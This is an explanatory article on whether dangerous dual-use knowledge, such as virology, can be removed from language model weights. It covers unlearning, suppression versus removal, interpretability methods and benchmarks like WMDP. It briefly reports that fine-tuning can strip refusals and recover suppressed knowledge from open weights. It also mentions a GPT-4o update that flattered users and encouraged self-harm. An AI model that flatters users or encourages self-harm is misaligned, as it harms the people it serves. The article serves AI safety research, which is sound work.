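# Separating beneficial capability from misuse potential in model weights

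## Why one set of weights serves both safe and harmful uses

A vaccine researcher has to know how a virus gets into human cells, how to grow it in a laboratory and what makes one strain more dangerous than another. Someone who wants to start an outbreak needs much of the same knowledge. Virology is the usual example of dual-use knowledge, which serves both legitimate and harmful ends. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* also gives the example of cybersecurity, where knowing how software breaks helps people both repair flaws and exploit them. Sometimes very little separates the two uses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an early demonstration in which researchers made trivial modifications to a tool designed to make molecules less toxic and used it to make them more toxic.

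Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text on all these subjects. Training produces one large collection of numbers, called the model's weights, which both the vaccine researcher and the attacker can use. AI safety researchers are trying to remove a model's potential for misuse while keeping its beneficial capabilities. A capability is the ability to perform a type of task, whether or not the model normally shows it. How far they can succeed depends first on what weights are and how knowledge gets into them.

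### How training puts knowledge into the weights

A neural network consists of many simple processing units in layers. The strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight, or parameter. Most research models in this field have between tens of millions and 8 billion weights, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has about 120 billion.

The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. The first and largest stage, pretraining, consists of predicting text. The network receives a passage and has to predict the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. *PretrainRL* (2026) gives the standard formula for the penalty, or loss, that training tries to make small:

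$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}} \sum_{i} \log P(x_i \mid x_{<i};\, \theta)$$

Here $x$ is a passage from the training text $\mathcal{D}$, $x_i$ is its $i$-th token, $x_{<i}$ is everything before that token, and $\theta$ stands for all the weights. The penalty for a token is about 0.1 if the network gave the correct token a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the probability was 0.01. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty.

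A network learns facts by being trained to predict text, without anyone entering them directly. When a passage begins "The capital of Canada is", the penalty is small if the network gives "Ottawa" a high probability, which it can do reliably only if its weights somehow encode the fact. The network learns grammar and word meaning the same way. This is why *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) defines a model's knowledge as its ability to produce factual outputs for inputs about the real world.

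*LMEnt* (2025) tested a one-billion-parameter model's knowledge of facts every 20,000 training steps. The model had learned some facts by the first test, then kept learning some and forgetting others, with the largest share of learning in the last 20,000 steps. How often a fact appeared in the training text did not fully explain whether the model retained it.

The formula has a term for the passage and a term for the weights, but none for what a reader might do with the passage. A sentence about how a virus binds to a cell changes the weights by the same arithmetic whether it appears in a vaccine paper or in an attacker's notes. Harmfulness depends on context, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, so adding a label for it would not be simple. Hazardous and benign tasks also share vocabulary and reasoning pathways,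 according to *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026), so changing the weights to damage one tends to damage the other.

Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller set of data. A developer might fine-tune a model on radiological images, reward it for answers that people prefer, or teach it to refuse dangerous requests. Pretraining a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Fine-tuning can take far less time and computing power. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that removing it afterwards is hard.

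### Knowledge, skill, willingness and misuse potential

People often speak of a "dangerous model" as if danger were one property. At least four things go into it.

Knowledge, in the narrow sense, means facts, while skill means being able to carry out a procedure, such as writing a program that works. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) tested knowledge by asking models geography questions, and skill by running the models' Perl programs and checking the results. A model can have one without the other. Proud and Fram note that an edited model can keep producing plausible-looking code long after the code has stopped running.

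A model's willingness is how often it uses its knowledge or skill when a user asks, rather than refusing; the term implies no inner attitude. Willingness is only loosely tied to capability, as SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, saw when it tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the variants it assessed shared one checkpoint (a saved state of the model) but had different safeguards. Every variant with full production safeguards refused the requests in a benchmark on evading screening. An early variant without the external classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers) rarely refused them, and OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused them all. SecureBio still rated the model highly capable across its benchmarks. Refusal training and classifiers make dangerous answers rarer, but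 they don't change the stored knowledge, as Anthropic acknowledges of its own safeguards.

Misuse potential also depends on who is using the model and what else they have. An attacker with excellent instructions still needs equipment, regulated materials and practical skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested this in a trial where novices attempted a series of virology laboratory tasks, some with access to language models and the rest with only the internet. Four of the 77 people with model access (5.2%) completed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

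That result is very uncertain because only nine people succeeded. The data are consistent with a model cutting the chance of success to a quarter, multiplying it by 2.6, or anything in between. Among participants who stayed for the whole study, 79.7% of those with a model succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of those without one, which is one sign that the models helped. The models also date from mid-2025, which is old for this field. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a different study in which models without safeguards gave substantial assistance, compared with the internet alone, on stand-in tasks for acquiring a bioweapon.

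The trial does show that nearly everyone still failed with these models. Yet OpenAI's o3, another 2025 model, had outperformed 94% of experts on a test of troubleshooting virology protocols. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) mainly concerns this gap between high scores on written tests and novices' success in the laboratory. Removing knowledge from a model therefore reduces misuse only where lack of knowledge was what held the attacker back. Other defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, restrict access to materials instead.

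### The problem stated formally

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, put the goal in a compact form. Take datasets $\mathcal{D}_1, \dots, \mathcal{D}_N$, where $\mathcal{D}_1$ is general text and each of the others represents one dual-use subject. Their realistic experiments had four such subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. A capability profile $S$ is the set of capabilities that one version of the model should have, and it always includes the general ones. The dual-use subjects inside the profile make up the retain set, and those outside it make up the forget set:

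$$\mathcal{R} = S \setminus \{1\}, \qquad \mathcal{F} = \{2, \dots, N\} \setminus S$$

Number virology as 2. A version for a vetted virology laboratory has $S = \{1, 2\}$, so virology belongs to the retain set and the other three subjects to the forget set. In a version for the general public, with $S = \{1\}$, virology moves to the forget set. (Other researchers generally count general text as part of the retain set too.) For every profile the developer wants a model $\mathcal{M}_S$ such that

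$$\ell(\mathcal{M}_S, \mathcal{D}_i) \text{ is low for } i \in S, \qquad \ell(\mathcal{M}_S, \mathcal{D}_j) \text{ is high for } j \in \mathcal{F}$$

where $\ell$ is the next-token loss on text held back from training. Roland and colleagues add a limit on cost: producing all the versions together may take no more computing than one ordinary training run. Without that limit the developer could simply train a separate model for each profile.

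Loss is useful because researchers can compute it on any text, but it is an indirect measure, and Roland and colleagues accept that it may not fully capture capability. Poor prediction of virology papers is strong evidence that a model is weak at virology, but the outcome that matters is what a user can do with the model.

The forget set is also only a stand-in for the capability being removed. When someone asks a company to delete their personal records, those records are the whole target, but no such list exists for a dangerous capability. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, therefore treat the forget set as a collection of examples that demonstrate the capability, which need not come from the training data. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, think this makes controlling capabilities much harder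 than deleting data, because a model may rebuild a lost capability by recombining harmless knowledge it kept. The model can then do badly on every example in the forget set and still be able to help with the dangerous tasks those examples represent.

So far the statement describes a model that everyone leaves alone. An attacker will not, and the developer also has to consider elicitation: any attempt to bring out the most a model can do, by prompting or by fine-tuning. Proud and Fram build this in. Let $\theta_0$ be the original weights and $\theta$ the edited ones. Slightly simplified, their two conditions are

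$$U(\theta_0) - U(\theta) \le \epsilon, \qquad M_f\big(a(\theta)\big) \le \tau \ \text{ for every } a \in \mathcal{A}(B) \text{ and every } f \in F$$

The score $U$ measures useful ability, and the left-hand condition caps its loss at $\epsilon$. For example, when Proud and Fram tried to remove Perl, they required the share of working programs to fall by less than 0.10 in both Python and Bash. In the right-hand condition, $a$ is an attempt at recovery, $\mathcal{A}(B)$ is the set of all such attempts within a budget $B$, and $f$ is a way of asking, drawn from a set of formats $F$. $M_f$ is the model's score on the unwanted capability, which must not exceed $\tau$. This limit must hold for every attempt and every format, so the condition fails if even one attempt succeeds.

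The budget is necessary because someone with enough computing power can train a new model from scratch. As Proud and Fram say, this means no change to the weights makes recovery impossible. A developer can only make recovery more expensive.

### Removal and suppression

Two models can give the same answers but differ in how hard it is to recover an unwanted capability from them. Lee and colleagues built such a pair. They trained one model, with 100 million parameters, on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, with Korean standing in for the dangerous subject. They trained another, which they call the oracle, on the English alone. A developer would ideally want a model like the oracle, because it never learned the unwanted material.

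Lee and colleagues then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs in both languages until the two were almost indistinguishable. Judged by its outputs, the copy had lost its Korean. But when they fine-tuned both models on Korean text for 500 steps, the copy relearned the language quickly, while the oracle was much slower. They had also trained a randomly initialized network to imitate the oracle, and it learned Korean at about the oracle's pace. They found the same pattern in arithmetic, where multiplication and division were the forget set.

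Since the outputs matched, the difference had to be in the weights. The copy's Korean was suppressed, meaning that the knowledge was still in the weights but the model did not normally show it. Knowledge is removed when the model no longer has it and would need nearly as much training to relearn it as to learn it from scratch. Tests of ordinary behaviour cannot distinguish suppression from removal, and much of the disagreement over particular methods is about which one they achieve.

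Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that a model can contain no information about a task at release and still learn it quickly. A developer who wants a model that lacks the knowledge and is slow to regain it therefore has to measure the two properties separately.

### Where developers can intervene, and what open weights change

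A developer can act at four points. Before training, they can filter dual-use text out of the pretraining data, as *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested. During training, they can change how the network learns, either by steering dual-use material into removable parts, as Roland and colleagues do, or by suppressing a subject while pretraining continues, as *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) did with medical knowledge. After training, they can edit the weights to remove chosen knowledge, which is called unlearning. Or they can leave the knowledge in place and restrict access to it. Anthropic does this by offering one underlying model as Claude Fable 5 and, with some safeguards lifted for a small group, as Claude Mythos 5.

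Restricting access works only while the developer controls the weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and receives users' requests there, so it can screen requests, watch for misuse and cut people off. Anyone can download, change and run the weights of an open-weight model. Its input and output filters are separate programs, so someone running their own copy can leave them out. Fine-tuning can also undo the model's trained refusals, and nobody monitors use across all the copies.

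A developer also cannot recall model weights once they are released. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases from 2025. When outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI returned to the previous version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. A hosting site can delete its copy, but the copies on other people's machines remain.

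Refusing to release weights also has drawbacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that open models let researchers with little money study them, developers adapt them to minority languages, and users with sensitive data run them without sharing it. In early 2026, it estimated that the best open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, China has embraced open weights, and researchers say this is narrowing its capability gap with the United States.

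Before releasing an open-weight model, a developer has to judge what other people could turn it into. For *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and it still did worse than o3, a closed model. That was a reasonable comparison in August 2025. But elicitation techniques improve while the weights stay in circulation, so such an estimate can go out of date when the developer can no longer recall the model.

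Closed models carry a milder version of the same risk, since someone could steal the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* stated that there was no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, but that it was doubtful that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers. Once weights are released or stolen, restricting access no longer offers any protection, and the only remaining safeguards are those the developer built into the data, the training or the weights beforehand.

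## Where knowledge sits in the weights and how far it can be located

Removing dangerous knowledge would be simplest if each subject occupied its own weights, which a developer could find and delete. Interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, has produced several methods for locating a model's knowledge, but they have helped less with removing it than researchers expected.

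### How a layer stores and retrieves a fact

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token of a passage as a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it. Each layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which copy information between tokens. In "The Space Needle is in the city of", they add information about the Space Needle to the vector for the last word. The second is an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token's vector separately. Most researchers look for facts in the MLPs. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

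Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, treat the MLP as a memory made of keys and values. With the keys written out, and leaving aside some details of modern models, its output for a vector $x$ is

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = \sigma(k_i \cdot x)$$

Each index $i$ refers to one neuron, whose key $k_i$ and value $v_i$ are lists of weights. The activation $a_i$ is large when $x$ matches the key, and the function $\sigma$ keeps it near zero when the match is poor. The layer adds each neuron's value to the token's vector in proportion to its activation.

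Suppose one neuron's key matches vectors that carry information about the Space Needle, and its value points in the direction that makes "Seattle" more likely. If the activation is 3, the layer adds three times that value to its output. In real models, a concept can be spread over many neurons, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite evidence that attention heads store some knowledge too.

### Why one neuron can serve many concepts

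Many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, meaning a pattern across many neurons, instead of its own neuron.

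A space of 4,096 dimensions has at most 4,096 directions that are all perpendicular to one another, but it has far more that are nearly perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular, and for two directions picked at random in this space it is typically only about 0.016 in size. A model can therefore give each concept its own direction even when it has more concepts than dimensions. The overlaps do little harm as long as few concepts are active at once, but deleting a neuron damages every concept whose direction uses it.

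The connections between concepts can also be misleading. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) study connections that are useless or harmful to the model's behaviour. These arise because all the model's components communicate through the same limited vector. Two concepts that never occur together in real text can still be strongly connected in the weights, so reading the weights alone may suggest a mechanism that the model doesn't use.

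Researchers disagree about how common superposition is. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability startup Goodfire, argues that the field misread its early evidence, some of which Cammarata helped find. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responded to a V shape that cats and cars share. Counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. The figure depends on what counts as one job, and Cammarata calls the whole argument a working hypothesis.

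Some of the follow-up data are more solid. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a related model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. They also wrote short descriptions of neurons, which let another model tell passages where a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. They still found some genuinely polysemantic neurons. Chris Potts of Stanford told MIT Technology Review that Cammarata's essay was little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put current understanding of top models' inner workings at less than 0.01%. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also disputes the essay.

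Even if Cammarata is right, a neuron that responded only to how viruses bind to cells would still serve both safe and harmful uses.

### What the main methods of inspection can show

Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing in 2022. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, describe how it works. The researcher starts with a prompt about a fact the model knows, runs it, and saves the vectors at every layer. The next run adds random noise to the subject of the prompt. In the Space Needle example, this lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The researcher then repeats the noisy run many times, each time putting back the saved vector for one token at one layer, or at a few neighbouring layers, and calculates how much of the lost probability returns:

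$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

If putting back one vector raised the probability to 0.5, the effect would be about 0.54. The result is a grid with an effect for every token and layer. This grid shows where information about the answer is during computation, which is not quite the same as which weights store it. Meng and colleagues nevertheless used the average effects to decide where to edit. Their editing method, ROME, changes one MLP matrix to replace one fact with another.

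*Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) tries to locate knowledge in individual weights rather than vectors. Its method swaps internal activity between runs on 128 matched prompts, narrowing the search from a layer to one part of the layer and then to a single weight matrix. Within that matrix, it multiplies each weight by the gradient of the loss, which measures how sensitive the loss is to that weight, and selects the weights with the highest scores. The swaps give causal evidence only down to the level of the matrix, and the paper acknowledges that its choice of weights within the matrix is an estimate.

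Sparse autoencoders deal with superposition more directly. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, which researchers train on the vectors from inside the model they are studying. It learns to rewrite each vector $x$ as a sum of a few items from a long list of features:

$$x \approx \sum_{f=1}^{k} m_f w_f, \qquad \text{with most } m_f = 0$$

Here $w_f$ is the direction of feature $f$, $m_f$ is how strongly it is present, and $k$ is much larger than the number of dimensions in $x$. A researcher can interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it or the words it makes more likely, and then test the interpretation by suppressing the feature. (Researchers also use these features to label tokens when filtering training data.)

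The rewriting loses information. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a model made its predictions about as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth of the computing power. A more basic worry is that a feature can look meaningful when it isn't. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random and which have therefore learned nothing. They want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives.

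Parameter decomposition splits up the weights themselves instead of the vectors. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses a version of it in which the pieces have to add up to the original weights, with a correction $\Delta$ for whatever they miss:

$$W = \sum_c W_c + \Delta$$

The method splits the model's weights into components, chosen so that the model needs as few as possible on any one input. Ablating the other components (switching them off) should then leave the output almost unchanged, even when an adversary chooses which ones to ablate. A researcher can interpret the components and, in principle, delete them. Those in attention layers had specific, interpretable roles but typically spanned several heads, so deleting a whole head would have been the wrong way to remove one. The paper also describes changing one of the model's algorithms by hand, though that is far from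 deleting a subject as broad as virology.

### Whether locating knowledge makes it removable

Hase and colleagues checked whether causal tracing finds the best place to edit. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly. Then they used ROME to replace each true answer with a false one, trying the edit at nine layers. If tracing reveals where the model stores a fact, edits should work best at the layers with the strongest tracing effects.

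They found no such pattern. At layer 6, ROME's default, edits worked slightly worse for facts with stronger tracing effects (a correlation of −0.13), and at most layers the correlation was near zero. Layer choice alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

One reason is that ROME worked almost everywhere. Its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. If an edit works at nearly any layer, a researcher gains little from finding the right one. A plausible explanation is that all the layers add to the same vector, so a change at one layer can outweigh what another contributes. In that case, the edit might suppress the original fact without removing it from the weights.

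Hase and colleagues also tried other versions of the task, including erasing a fact without replacing it. Tracing was most informative in a version they designed to resemble tracing, but even there the choice of layer predicted success far better.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues, a different group from the one that ran the Korean experiment, asked the same question about unlearning in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (2025). *LACUNA* (2026) describes this line of work as finding that success at editing or unlearning does not causally depend on changing the weights that localization methods select.

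This could mean that location doesn't matter, or that the methods select the wrong weights. Comparing one localization method with another can't settle it, since both may be wrong. *LACUNA* therefore fixes which weights will hold a piece of knowledge before the model sees the data, so that researchers can compare a method's choice with a known answer. (Placing knowledge in chosen weights can also be a safeguard in itself.)

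Localization has had some successes. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) studies models that process both images and text, and combines causal tracing with weight transplants and interference analysis. The MLP layers it located were important for making a model selectively forget identities using only the forget set. The paper distinguishes components that help produce an answer from those that store the knowledge in an editable form. Causal tracing alone detects the first kind, which may be why it did so badly in Hase and colleagues' experiment.

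Gur-Arieh and colleagues' method, PISCES, is a more direct attempt to locate and delete a concept, such as Harry Potter. They search a sparse autoencoder for features that make words connected with the concept more likely, and check the candidates by hand. They then use the autoencoder to rewrite the MLP's value vectors, the $v_i$ above, in terms of features. Where a feature of the concept is strong, they set it to a negative number, convert the vector back, and replace the original with the result.

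They tried this on 11 concepts in two models, asking 50 questions about each concept along with questions on similar subjects (for Harry Potter, these included *The Lord of the Rings*). Then they fine-tuned the edited model on text about the concept, leaving out any passages that contained the answers. A model that recovers the answers without seeing them must still have held much of the knowledge. The table compares PISCES with RMU, a common unlearning method that pushes the model's internal activity on forget-set text towards a random direction. All figures are percentages of the original model's score.

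| Model and method | Target concept | Similar subjects | General knowledge | Target concept after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B, RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |

On Llama, the two methods perform about equally before fine-tuning. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) also found them comparable when it retested them on eight concepts with open-ended questions. PISCES's advantage is that its edits hold up better under fine-tuning, which suggests that finding the right directions helps. Even so, fine-tuning without the answers raised the Llama model from 7.7% to 65.4% of its original accuracy, so PISCES had suppressed much of the knowledge rather than removed it.

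PISCES is also limited to erasing what the autoencoder has captured. It did best on concepts with clear features, such as golf and baseball, and worse on uranium, which had none. That is discouraging because uranium is much closer to the subjects that worry AI safety researchers.

### Entanglement

Even if a developer located harmful knowledge perfectly, harmless knowledge could be in the same place. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) defines entanglement as the degree to which the knowledge to keep and the knowledge to forget share internal representations, processing pathways or weights.

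A small example shows the cost. Suppose a harmful task reads the direction $m = (1, 0)$ and a harmless one reads $h = (0.8, 0.6)$. Both have length 1, and their cosine is 0.8. Deleting the harmful direction means subtracting whatever part of a vector lies along $m$, which turns $h$ into

$$h' = h - (h \cdot m)\,m = (0.8,\ 0.6) - 0.8 \times (1,\ 0) = (0,\ 0.6)$$

The remaining vector $h'$ has 0.6 of the length of the harmless direction $h$ and points in a different direction. If the harmless task still reads along $h$, a signal that used to arrive at strength 1 arrives at $h' \cdot h = 0.36$, a greater loss than the shorter length alone would cause.

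If a developer can delete one concept's direction instead of whole neurons, another concept's direction keeps a fraction $\sqrt{1 - c^2}$ of its length, where $c$ is the cosine between the two directions. For two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, this fraction is about 0.9999, so the deletion barely affects unrelated concepts, even if they share neurons with the deleted one. It does more damage to related concepts, which make up most dual-use knowledge. The fraction falls to 0.87 at a cosine of 0.5 and to 0.31 at a cosine of 0.95.

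Unlike the toy example, real tasks use many directions in many layers, so either task may have other routes to the same information. If the harmful task has them, the deletion fails to stop it. Networks are also nonlinear, so reducing a signal to 0.36 of its strength might make no difference or might make the task fail completely. Further training on harmless data could amplify what remains, unless the cosine were 1 and nothing remained. The example also gives the two directions, which a researcher has to estimate in a real model.

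Wybitul and colleagues tested whether entanglement has this effect in real networks. They trained six models, each with 254 million parameters, on the same English Wikipedia text, about 3.7% of which was biology. The models differed in the share of training steps that directed biology into a small group of weights, from none to all. Measurements of the models' internal vectors confirmed that a larger share made biology more distinct from other subjects. They then applied three standard unlearning methods to every model and compared the damage to unrelated knowledge at the same level of forgetting.

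Under two of the three methods, including RMU, the least entangled models were damaged about a quarter as much as the most entangled one. Under the third, the damage was only 1.3 times lower, and the error ranges overlapped. Boundary knowledge, meaning harmless knowledge close to the forget set, was damaged more than knowledge of distant subjects. The boundary subjects included medicine and chemistry, which the unlearning methods had no data to protect.

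All six models learned from the same text, so how entangled a subject is depends partly on how the developer trains the model. But these are small models, and Wybitul and colleagues say that changing the training may have altered more than entanglement.

### Facts and general skills

These experiments don't test whether facts are easier to separate than general skills. Hase and colleagues used facts with a subject, a relation and an object, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues asked questions about named concepts. A researcher can add noise to a name or search for words related to it. A skill such as finding the fault in a failed experiment has no name in the prompt and applies to many subjects, so it probably shares more structure with harmless uses. Proud and Fram's localization tests also failed, which gives little reason for optimism.

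How much else depends on a piece of knowledge is probably a better guide to how separable it is than whether it is a fact or a skill. Little else depends on knowing the capital of Canada, but knowledge of how viruses enter cells is also factual and is tied to a great deal of biology and medicine. Some skills are narrow, such as writing Lisp, which has its own vocabulary and syntax, although it shares general programming ability with other languages. If so, removing an isolated fact about one pathogen might do little damage to a model's other abilities, while removing the ability to troubleshoot laboratory work might do much more.

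### How researchers now judge full explanations

A complete explanation of a network would show which components beneficial and harmful uses both need. Anthropic's interpretability team worked towards one for years, trying to break models down into interpretable components and describe how they interact. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that a complete explanation has proven difficult, and that the team has shifted towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Cammarata is more hopeful about understanding networks in detail.

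Lindsey reports more progress with translating a model's internal activity into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) present one method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of the model describes an activation vector in words, and another copy tries to reconstruct the vector from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the descriptions tend to become more informative, but it doesn't directly require them to be faithful.

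Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on such tools, though Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. The tools could help a developer notice that a model is drawing on knowledge of virology during a conversation. They don't identify the weights that hold that knowledge, so for now they are more useful for monitoring a model than for removing knowledge from it.

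## Testing what a model can do

Researchers can't yet determine what a model knows by examining its weights, so they infer it from the model's behavior. A model that repeatedly gives correct instructions for a laboratory procedure has the knowledge, but a model that fails may lack it or may have been asked in the wrong way. Proud and Fram's condition for removal has to hold for every way of asking and every recovery attempt within a budget, and nobody can try them all.

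### Why failures are weak evidence

Suppose a tester draws $n$ prompts at random from a large collection and the model fails every one. If its true success rate on the collection is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. After 300 failures, a success rate above 1% is therefore unlikely. But 1% may be enough for an attacker who can recognise a good answer, since 300 attempts at that rate produce at least one success about 95% of the time. The calculation also applies only to prompts from the same collection, and attackers can write their own.

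A small change to a prompt can greatly change a test's result. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents (models that use tools and work through many steps) records from real drug-discovery and genomics laboratories and asked them to choose the next experiment. The agents rarely chose the right one, but one-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge. Someone who saw only the first result could easily have concluded that they lacked it.

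### Multiple choice, cloze, free answers and full tasks

The easiest tests to run use multiple choice, because a program can mark thousands of answers without human help. The model only has to select the right answer, which is easier than producing it. With four options, a model without the relevant knowledge scores about 25% by guessing, or more if the wording of the options gives the answer away.

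Cloze scoring hides the options. The tester gives the model the question alone and calculates how probable the model finds each answer:

$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{1}{|a|} \sum_{i=1}^{|a|} \log P(a_i \mid q,\, a_{<i})$$

Here $q$ is the question and $a$ is an answer of $|a|$ tokens. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Dividing by the length stops long answers from losing just because they have more tokens. For example, suppose one answer has two tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, and another has six tokens, each with a probability of 0.6. The short answer has the higher total log-probability (−1.39 against −3.06), but the long one wins because its average is higher (−0.51 against −0.69).

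Under cloze scoring, a model can't compare the options and eliminate the weak ones. But it can still lose marks if it would word the right answer differently, and the method doesn't work for questions that begin "Which of the following". It also doesn't show whether the model would write the answer if a user asked.

Free-response questions directly test what a model can do. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless proxy for a dangerous subject. They removed medical text, either as whole documents or as individual tokens, from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Models trained with either kind of filtering scored near chance on multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Scores that low leave little room for multiple-choice tests to show differences.

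Token filtering did much more damage than document filtering when the models had to write answers to common health questions. Rathi and Radford report its effect on correctness as tenfold in one place and up to twentyfold in another. Some answers repeated a phrase over and over, and others were fluent but completely false. The models still followed ordinary instructions about as well as before, so they had not simply lost the ability to write an answer.

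The drawback is that a person or a model has to grade the answers. Rathi and Radford used another model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge relevance, coherence and correctness, so any mistakes it made affected the scores.

Testing models on full tasks comes closest to real use. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in which agents interpret raw experimental data. *LabBench* has only 20 tasks, each marked on 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, but the 95% intervals run from about 33% to 49% because each agent attempted each task once. The scores also reflect the software around the model, since Reilly and colleagues ran each agent with its own vendor's tools.

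Passing a full task is strong evidence that a model has the capability being tested. If a model fails the task, that is weaker evidence that it lacks the knowledge than failing a simple question would be, because one bad decision can ruin a task the model otherwise understands.

### The WMDP benchmark

Much of the research on removing dangerous knowledge relies on one multiple-choice benchmark, WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which Li and colleagues released in 2024. It covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. WMDP-Bio, the biology part, has 1,273 questions with four options each. Its topics include dual-use virology, the history and nature of bioweapons, methods for building viruses from genetic sequences, and viral vectors, which are viruses that carry genes into cells. One question asks which vector works efficiently in both dividing and non-dividing cells, which a gene therapist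 would need to know.

The benchmark measures proxy knowledge, which *Deep Ignorance* describes as a prerequisite for dangerous work but not unsafe in itself. Researchers can therefore publish their questions and results. But someone could answer every question correctly and still be unable to make a weapon, and the test doesn't cover reading laboratory images, using tools or carrying out a long procedure. A very low score is more informative than a high one, because a model without the prerequisites probably can't help much with work that depends on them. But a developer might have removed the facts in the questions and missed more dangerous ones.

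The way researchers use the benchmark increases that risk. WMDP comes with a forget set of 24,453 scientific papers, including the sources for its questions. A method that uses these papers to decide what to remove is then tested on closely related material, so its score may overstate how much of the wider subject it has removed.

WMDP-Bio also has shortcuts. *Deep Ignorance* reports that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The paper's 6.9-billion-parameter model scored 52.8% after ordinary training, less than 7 points higher. Two versions trained on filtered data scored 39.9% and 41.2%, below the longest-answer rule but well above the 25% expected from guessing. The full benchmark can't show how much of that roughly 15-point margin over guessing comes from knowledge of biology and how much from test-taking.

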